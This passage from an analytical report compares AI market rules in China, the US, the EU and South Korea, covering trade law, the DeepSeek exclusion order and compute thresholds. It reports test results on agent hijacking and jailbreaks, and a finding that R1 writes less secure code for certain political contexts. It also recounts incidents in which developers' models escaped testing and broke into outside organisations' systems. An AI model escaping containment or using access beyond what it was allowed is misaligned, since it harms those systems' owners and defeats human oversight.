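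The classification matters because governments have fewer obligations under the GATS. They must treat services from different foreign countries equally, subject to listed exemptions, but national treatment applies only in the sectors each government has agreed to open. The GATS also imposes no general duty to base regulations on international standards or to choose the least restrictive regulation. Most lists of open sectors date from the 1990s, and China's dates from 2001, when it joined the WTO, so none mentions chatbots. A chatbot might count as data processing, an online information service or a telecoms service, and a government may have promised different access for each.

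Old trade commitments can cover new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included electronic distribution, although China said it had meant only physical products. In 2005 it had ruled that an American ban on foreign gambling websites amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. A ban on foreign AI models could break the same rule if the government imposing it had opened the relevant sector.

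The 2009 case also concerned a Chinese rule that only state-owned companies could import certain books, films and recordings. China defended the rule as necessary for checking the content of these imports. The judges accepted that China could censor imports to protect public morals, but found that the government could check the content itself without reserving importing for state companies. The same reasoning would weaken the defense of a rule that made foreign AI developers work through a state-linked competitor for safety or censorship.

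The GATS has its own security exception, worded almost the same as the GATT's. It also requires members to inform each other of security measures "to the fullest extent possible". Panels would probably ask the same questions about an emergency as under the GATT, so a general fear of foreign AI would not be enough to justify a measure.

Governments already discuss AI rules in the committee on technical barriers, even though the agreement may not cover many of the models concerned. The European Union notified its draft AI Act there in 2021. Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, uses the Act as an example and describes the committee as a unique forum for reviewing national AI rules before they cause disputes. That seems right for early warning, but the same limits apply to AI as to other products. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* also examines AI notifications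 and trade concerns in the committee, and treats applying the agreement to AI as a legal problem in itself because AI is part of both goods and services.

Another difficulty is that the leading AI developers come from so few countries. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) points out that European rules on disclosing training data may look discriminatory even if that is not their intent, because most high-risk models are American or Chinese. Under the test from the cigarette case, the uneven burden alone would not settle the dispute, but the European Union would have to show that it came entirely from differences in risk. A complainant would look for a similarly risky European model that the rules exempted, as the American law had exempted menthol cigarettes.

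## AI approval rules and bans in China and the United States

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and each government restricts the other country's models. China requires every public chatbot to pass an examination before launch, regardless of who built it. The United States has no such general examination, but in July 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. The Chinese system resembles a technical regulation with conformity assessment, while the American order excludes products by origin.

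### What a public AI service must do in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that ruled against Micron, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to almost every public chatbot.

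The numbers are in a technical document, TC260-003, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. A developer that follows it has to do roughly the following:

1. Check the training data. The developer samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. People then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the finished collection, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
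2. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these come under violating "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. The others include discrimination, breach of privacy and inaccuracy.
3. Put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
4. Test refusals with two more sets of questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.
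5. Send the results to the CAC's provincial office, with a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and other documents. The provincial office runs its own tests and passes the application to the national regulator.
6. Keep monitoring the service after launch, stop illegal output, and report it.

The refusal test uses at least 300 forbidden questions and at least 300 permitted ones, and a model can fail by answering 16 of the forbidden questions. The permitted questions include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

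A company has to wait for the regulator's acceptance before it launches, so the process works like a licence, although officials call it a filing. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, keeps most of the same tests. The "T" in its number marks it as voluntary. But a developer that ignored it would still have trouble getting through the filing, so in practice it differs little from a technical regulation.

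### Can a company build on a foreign model?

Under TC260-003, a company that builds a public service on someone else's foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath an application) must choose one that the authorities have already accepted. The clause doesn't mention nationality, but it means a Chinese company can't offer the public a service based on GPT, Claude or Gemini unless the regulator has accepted that model.

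The clause seems to be missing from the 2025 national standard, but this probably makes little difference. An application that calls an accepted model can go through a simpler registration with the provincial office, while one built on any other model needs the full filing, including checks on the model's training data. A Chinese company that had only rented access to an American model, or downloaded its weights, could not inspect that data.

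The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 117 generative AI products by March of that year, none of them from a foreign developer. By the end of March 2025 the total had reached 346, and it still included no leading American model. A CAC official told the Financial Times in late 2024 that a foreign company would face a long and difficult process unless it worked with a Chinese partner whose model had already passed.

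The absence of American models in China is weaker evidence of exclusion than it looks, because the main American developers have not tried to enter. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China and began blocking API access from there in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A better test is how China treats a foreign company that wants Chinese customers and is willing to follow Chinese rules.

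### Apple's need for a Chinese partner

Apple is such a company, and had already added WAPI to its phones to sell them in China. In October 2024 it launched Apple Intelligence in the United States. Its features summarise messages, rewrite text and edit pictures. Some requests run on a small Apple model in the phone and others on a larger one on Apple's servers. Users can also send a question to ChatGPT.

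None of these arrangements met the Chinese rules. OpenAI didn't serve China, and Apple's own models had not gone through the filing process. Apple could have applied for approval of its own models, which would have meant explaining their training data and teaching them what to refuse in Chinese, or found a partner with an approved model. According to The Information, Apple first worked with Baidu, then considered several other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, before choosing Alibaba. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership in February 2025.

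Alibaba's main role may have been to supervise Apple's models. Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to keep its own models on the phone and add a layer of Alibaba software that would censor their output as the government required. If so, Alibaba was selling a way to comply with Chinese rules as well as a model, much as the licensed WAPI firms would have done. The arrangement differed from WAPI in that Apple could choose among several competing developers, and nothing suggests that it had to give Alibaba its chip designs.

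Apple's partnership with Alibaba did not bring quick approval for its AI features in China. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was delaying the application because of the trade dispute with the United States. American officials also disliked the partnership because it could help Alibaba improve its models, according to the New York Times. iPhones sold in China still lacked the features in January 2026.

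It is hard to tell how much the delay cost Apple. Its revenue from Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, fell 8 percent in fiscal 2024, before the features were available anywhere. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose 38 percent from a year earlier to about $25.5 billion, although Huawei and Xiaomi phones had AI assistants and Apple's didn't. Chinese customers evidently bought new iPhones for other reasons, so the delay gave phone makers at most modest protection. It was worth more to Alibaba, which gained Apple as a customer when Apple might otherwise have used only its own technology.

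### Political control or protection?

The Chinese tests appear designed for political control. A developer has to write at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values" and for each kind of discrimination, but the minimum is only 20 for each remaining risk, such as breach of privacy. Chinese developers have to pass the tests too. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to the press in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. In 2024, according to the Financial Times, officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with batches of politically sensitive questions.

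The exemption for internal use is also easier to explain by censorship than by protectionism. A government that mainly wanted to reserve sales for domestic developers would want the rules to cover business customers, who are among the most valuable buyers of AI. It can exempt them if its concern is what the public reads.

However, the same rules also serve industrial policy. The Measures commit the state to encouraging independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software. In an April 2023 draft, the regulator proposed stricter duties, such as guaranteeing that training data was true, but relaxed them after developers objected. Chinese companies benefited most because they were the ones in the market. Older restrictions on foreign ownership of internet services are another obstacle for foreign companies, regardless of what their models write.

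Censorship explains why a foreign model must pass the tests, but not why a company such as Apple should need a Chinese competitor's help to pass them. The government could publish an approved filter, or license one to anyone, and judge the finished service by its answers. In the WTO case over imported books and films, the judges rejected a similar requirement to use state-owned importers because the government could check the content itself. If Apple's own models passed the tests and the regulator still refused them, protection or retaliation would be a better explanation than censorship. The reported link between the delay and the trade dispute already suggests that officials use their discretion to bargain.

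### The American order against DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed that it had banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies in an order with a release date of 24 July. DHS printed the order, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, in an appendix to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, but China's commerce ministry protested as if it covered Chinese AI companies in general.

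The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of agencies that examines suppliers and recommends whether to exclude them. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council can use non-public information, and that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An excluded company can ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, which is more recourse than China's cybersecurity rules offered Micron.

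The US order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already have, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order doesn't apply to national security systems, but Congress had already restricted DeepSeek there, according to AGORA's summary of the law on intelligence systems, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the ban also covers contractors and subcontractors that serve the agencies.

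An agency that needed DeepSeek for an essential task had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. DHS didn't explain how to count the days, but if the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public learned of the order.

The published evidence is mostly about where data goes. DHS noted that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek's own service collects personal information from users, and their prompts could reveal what an agency is working on. DHS also cited research by NowSecure, a mobile security company, that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

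This is a good case for blocking DeepSeek's app and website, but a much weaker one for blocking products that other companies build on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an American company can run a copy on its own servers without sending any data to China. The flaws in the iPhone app don't affect such a copy. The warning about malware and vulnerabilities still applies, but DHS described these only as a possibility.

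A copy of DeepSeek's R1 model on American servers could still be dangerous in a way that is hard to detect. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on a test of R1's ability to write secure code. About 19 percent of the programs had security flaws when the request mentioned nothing sensitive. The share rose to 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike found no proof of sabotage and thought the effect might be an unintended result of political training. An agency that had tested R1 only with ordinary requests would have missed the effect.

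The objection to DeepSeek was the Chinese government's legal power over it, which would be the same if every shareholder were private. The state's financial interest in the company played no visible part in the decision. DHS described DeepSeek as "foreign, privately-owned" about a month after the company closed a funding round that a Chinese state fund was reported to be leading.

DHS also acted later than the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states, which had already banned DeepSeek from official devices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Virginia, Texas and New York acted within weeks of the chatbot's sudden popularity in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have covered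 other Chinese models.

Diplomacy affects these decisions in both directions. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid angering Beijing. The Entity List restricts exports to a company, so it serves a different purpose from the DHS order. Still, the delay shows that the government was willing to set aside a security recommendation for diplomatic reasons, which makes the timing of such measures a less reliable sign of how serious the danger is.

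### China's reply

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of administrative power to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The commerce ministry urged the United States to withdraw the order and use the two countries' existing dialogue on AI.

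The accusation of discrimination is correct in that DeepSeek has no technical condition to meet. But the order limits only what the American government and its suppliers use. Private citizens and companies in the United States can still use DeepSeek, while no company may offer the Chinese public an American chatbot without the CAC's approval. China applies similar reasoning to its own government offices, as its instructions on foreign processors and security software show.

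A proposal from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, fits China's complaint better. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (Subject to Inquiry, April 2026) reports that the proposal would allow contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those developed and produced in the United States. A French model would be excluded even though French law gives Chinese intelligence no access to it. Fear of hostile orders can't justify so broad a rule, just as it can't justify the American restrictions on drones from allied countries.

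The 2018 Act also applies to non-Chinese companies. Its first target, in 2025, was Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, and *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* records a later extension of that ban. In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) discussed the Act as one way the administration could exclude Anthropic, an American developer, during a dispute with the Pentagon. These examples make the Act look less like a trade barrier, but they also show how much discretion it gives officials.

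### What the American government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese models. In its first large comparison, in September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GovConExec's *NIST Review* counts 19 benchmarks in the comparison, on subjects ranging from software engineering to cybersecurity.

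CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instruction as those based on the leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

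The results for hijacking and harmful requests are good reasons for caution in an agency that lets a model read email or operate software. They are evidence of poor safeguards, which a developer can improve, and not of spying. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluators had found no backdoor or theft of data and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat. His criticism of the presentation is fair, but it doesn't address the test results.

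The US government framed its evaluation of DeepSeek in openly commercial terms. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists "performance, cost, security and adoption" as areas where DeepSeek lagged. Only security is a reason to keep a product out of an office, since buyers can judge for themselves whether a model is slow or expensive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates". CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, since part of its official mission is to protect American developers from burdensome foreign regulation.

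CAISI calculated that GPT-5-mini did comparable work for about 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models that November, found that low cost was driving American companies towards them. It added that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. The two findings are a year apart and concern different kinds of model. CAISI included a closed American model that customers can only rent, whereas the committee was concerned with models that companies can download and adapt.

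Later evaluations put the Chinese developers closer to the frontier but still behind it:

| Model tested | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 32.2 percent overall on hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models |

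The first two results come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. An estimate in months combines many benchmarks into one number, so it depends on which benchmarks the evaluators choose. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the think tank's report.

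CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that gives a model a known software flaw and requires it to develop a complete attack. A second government's involvement makes the result more credible. But Shen notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that the evaluators didn't name the American models used for comparison, so outsiders can't repeat it.

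Kimi K3's low score for hacking ability is also a weak argument for banning it, because it suggests that criminals would do better with an American model if they could get past its safeguards. An agency that wanted only to justify excluding Kimi K3 would have preferred a high score, which is some reason to trust the measurement.

The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese AI release. The assessment would include tests for hijacking and for ways around safeguards. The Chinese translation's editors replied that claims about such threats mainly serve to lobby for suppressing China, and that American hawks don't want Chinese developers to displace American ones. The recommendation would be easier to defend if the department ran the same tests on American releases and published both sets of results.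 In 72 hours, evaluators would be more likely to catch an obvious weakness than the kind of hidden behaviour that CrowdStrike described.

### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

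Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one reason among several.

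The complaint is mainly about lost property, although it has a security side. A copied model may acquire an ability without the safeguards that the original developer added, and the poor results for R1-0528 fit this concern. But distillation doesn't make a model more likely to spy on its users. The dates suggest that the ban wasn't punishment for distillation, since DHS issued the order in July, six weeks before it published the advisory, and the order didn't cite the advisory. Readers could easily think otherwise, because *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) discussed the ban alongside American companies' long-standing complaints about distillation.

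### What American developers asked for

In a March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, OpenAI proposed that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, compared it with Huawei, and warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. No state investment in DeepSeek was publicly known at the time, so the claim of control rested largely on Chinese law and the company's contacts with officials.

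In February 2026 OpenAI complained about distillation to the House committee on competition with China. The same month, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic mainly asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese competitors without banning their products.

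The companies had little to gain from federal sales alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 in August 2025, and several large departments had banned DeepSeek before DHS did. The companies have more to gain in the private market. A software company that hopes to sell to the government now has a reason to avoid DeepSeek in all its products, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Chinese models also hold down prices. The American think tank's report found them up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American models on a popular marketplace, so even customers who never use a Chinese model may benefit from the competition.

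The House committee gave commercial and security reasons together. Its chairmen compared Chinese AI with Huawei's cheap network equipment, which American operators later had to remove at public expense. They recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models companies already run, sharing information about threats, and penalising illicit copying. Building a better alternative is the least restrictive of these ideas, and it would help American customers even if fears about Chinese models proved exaggerated.

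### The five questions applied to both countries

| | China's filing system | American order against DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Same terms for foreign firms? | On paper. In practice a foreign firm needs a Chinese partner or a long review | No. DeepSeek has no technical condition to meet |
| Published test and findings? | The tests and accepted services are public, but not the reasons for a delay or refusal | The order and its main reasons are public, but not all the evidence |
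| Same rule for home products? | Yes. Chinese developers have to pass the same tests | The Act can cover American firms, but the risk DHS described comes from Chinese law |
| Less restrictive measure available? | Yes. Test a foreign service directly and offer a common censorship filter | Yes. Block DeepSeek's own service and test copies that run on American servers |
| Who gained, and can home firms supply? | Alibaba and other Chinese developers, which can supply the whole market | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though cheap American open-weight models are scarcer |

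China's system affects far more customers than the American order and does more to protect domestic developers, even if censorship is the main reason for it. The security argument for the American order is stronger, at least for the service DeepSeek runs from China. The part of the order about products built on DeepSeek's published weights goes beyond the evidence DHS disclosed. GSA's proposal would go further still, because it would give American developers an advantage over companies from friendly countries without identifying any risk in those companies' models.

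## Thresholds and exemptions in European and South Korean AI law

The American order against DeepSeek names the company it excludes, but a law can also treat foreign and domestic developers differently without naming them, by applying its duties only above a certain size or exempting a certain kind of product. The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. When European negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, probably only American models exceeded it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high.

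In the earlier example with one home firm and one foreign firm, suppose that a safety duty costs $5 a unit. If both firms have to comply, the home firm's profit falls from $277.8 to $225. If a threshold exempts the home firm, its profit rises to $336.1. Consumer surplus is also higher with the exemption, at $868.1 instead of $800, because the two firms sell more in total. But the country loses the safety benefit on the home firm's products. A threshold is therefore easy to defend if the products below it are less dangerous, but hard to defend if they are only smaller or cheaper to make.

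### How the European threshold works

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Developers estimate the total for training a language model by multiplying the number of parameters it uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In the table, the figures for Mistral Large 2 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, and the others come from applying this formula to numbers the developers published.

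| Model | Released | Training operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above the South Korean threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom, South Korea) | December 2025 | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (France) | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, United States) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
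| Grok 4 (xAI, United States) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely and harm public safety or society as a whole. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable, according to its official text of the provision, *Article 51*. The criteria, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation and the model's reach among European businesses. A popular Chinese model could therefore fall under the strict regime even if its training used less computation than the threshold.

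All developers of general-purpose models have some duties. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four more for models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
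2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Monitor, report and deal with serious incidents.
4. Protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks.

Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk. It helps DeepSeek and Alibaba as much as Mistral, a Paris company that became known for open-weight models, and OpenAI has released models that could qualify. It would therefore be a very poorly targeted way to protect European developers.

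### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the fight over the AI Act

In late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of these duties before the Act was finished. According to von Thun's *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, they argued that strict rules for general-purpose models would stop Europe from producing competitive AI companies. They proposed voluntary codes of conduct for the models and binding rules for applications built on them. The press reported that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, then the leading French and German AI start-ups, had lobbied their governments heavily for this approach.

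Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and had a stake in the company. He had called it "nonsense" to put regulation before innovation while he was a minister, so he didn't adopt that view for Mistral's sake. But as a former minister, he could probably get officials to listen when another start-up's adviser couldn't.

The attempt to avoid binding duties mostly failed. The European Parliament insisted on them, and negotiators agreed in December to impose the strictest ones only on the most powerful models. President Macron warned afterwards that Europe would have to reconsider the rules if they drove away its AI pioneers.

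The three governments tried to help home firms by weakening a safety rule for everyone. Fischer and Serra's model predicts this when a standard can't keep the foreign firm out, because compliance then only adds to the home firm's costs. OpenAI and Google could easily afford the European duties, so Mistral had little to gain from strict ones. In the worked example, scrapping the $5 duty for both firms raises the home firm's profit by $52.8 and the foreign firm's by $86.1. The proposal would not have met the definition of regulatory protectionism, because it did not disadvantage foreign firms. If the duties were worth having, helping home firms this way would have put the public at greater risk.

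American companies also wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Several members of the European Parliament then asked whether the campaign for a European champion had also served an American company. But the investment was small, and Mistral had good reasons of its own to oppose the duties.

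### Mistral's links to the French state

Mistral is a state-linked developer, because the French public investment bank Bpifrance has held a small stake in it since its first funding round in June 2023. When France argued for lighter rules, it therefore had a financial interest in the company. Mistral's largest outside investor is probably ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, which bought about 11 percent for €1.3 billion in September 2025. The French state is also a customer, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models.

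France's motives went well beyond dividends. Von Thun lists several rounds of public funding for AI since 2018 and Macron's stated wish for French AI "champions". Germany took much the same position on Aleph Alpha without a comparable stake, which suggests that a government's attachment to a champion matters more than its shareholding.

If Epoch's estimate is right, Mistral Large 2 passed the threshold in July 2024, only months after the negotiators had agreed on it. It is harder to tell whether Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, did too, because Mistral hasn't published the length of the training run. The company says it trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would take a little over three months to reach 10^25 operations at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

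Mistral has continued to lobby, and in July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The same month, Mistral agreed to follow the Act's voluntary code of practice, including the chapter on safety for the most powerful models. The EU later postponed many of the rules for high-risk applications to December 2027, but kept the duties for general-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold.

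### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

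The unit was already busy with incidents involving American developers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

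The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, on 11 September, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort.

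OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

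### Bias or a response to real incidents?

The incidents are sufficient reason to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their own, and a model that breaks into other organisations' computers is close to a central case of systemic risk under the Act. OpenAI had also failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. None of the incidents that Soares describes involved a European developer, so the choice of two American companies is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat Mistral.

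It is less clear how far the Act applies before a model is released. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions, and the drafters probably did not have in mind a laboratory test that spread outside the lab. The Commission argues that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers on an unreleased model. Reading the Act broadly would be good for safety, since some of the worst accidents may happen before release. It would look biased only if the Commission interpreted the exemption more generously for a European company.

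A small unit that relies on disclosures will also tend to investigate the companies that disclose most. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three AI safety groups. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Better verification would help show whether foreign and European developers get equal treatment. The groups also argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies, which in Yandle's terms was an appeal from "Baptists", who support a rule on moral grounds, to "bootleggers", who profit from it.

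### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law imposes special safety duties on a model's developer only if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

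The threshold does not seem to apply to any developer yet. When the law took effect, The Guardian reported in *South Korea's 'world-first' AI laws face pushback* (2026) that officials acknowledged no model in the world met it. Epoch estimated that Grok 4 used about five times the threshold's computing power, but outside estimates are rough, and the ministry may have thought that the model failed one of the other conditions. South Korean developers are far below the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1 would have needed about 50 times as much training to reach it. If the duties start to apply in the next few years, they will probably affect American developers first.

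This wouldn't by itself make the threshold protectionist. California's frontier AI law uses the same number to define the models it covers, and California has no apparent reason to favor SK Telecom over OpenAI. If South Korea's government had wanted to burden American developers, it could also have chosen 10^25, which would have covered many more of their models and still excluded A.X K1.

South Korea also requires a foreign company to appoint a local representative if it has no address or office in the country and meets any of three thresholds: more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in revenue the previous year, more than 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million South Korean users a day. The representative deals with the ministry and submits the safety reports. Domestic companies don't need one because the ministry can already reach them. The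 EU has a similar requirement, and Mätzler's company sells this service to foreign developers. The cost of a representative and the maximum fine of 30 million won are both trivial for a company with a trillion won in revenue, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

South Korean start-ups complained that the law favoured foreign companies. Every domestic developer has to follow the general rules, such as labelling AI-generated content, while a small foreign company without a representative is hard to pursue. In a survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, 98 percent of South Korean AI start-ups were unprepared for the law. Start-ups have a reason to exaggerate the burden, but foreign companies can find the law easier to ignore, even though it looks tougher on them.

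The South Korean government gives domestic developers much more direct financial help. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI, to develop national foundation models with public computing power and other support. The programme's budget was about 530 billion won. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver and NC AI after the first evaluation. Naver had broken the requirement to develop its model independently by using a component from Alibaba's Qwen models.

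That requirement discriminates by origin much more clearly than anything in the AI Basic Act, but it only determines who receives a subsidy, and foreign models stay on the market. Sykes's argument that some forms of protection are more wasteful than others supports South Korea's approach here. Public computing power is useful to domestic developers, whereas a safety rule designed to hurt their competitors would mostly produce paperwork. A government that has spent so much on domestic models may still be tempted to protect its investment later.

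### Are European digital rules protectionist?

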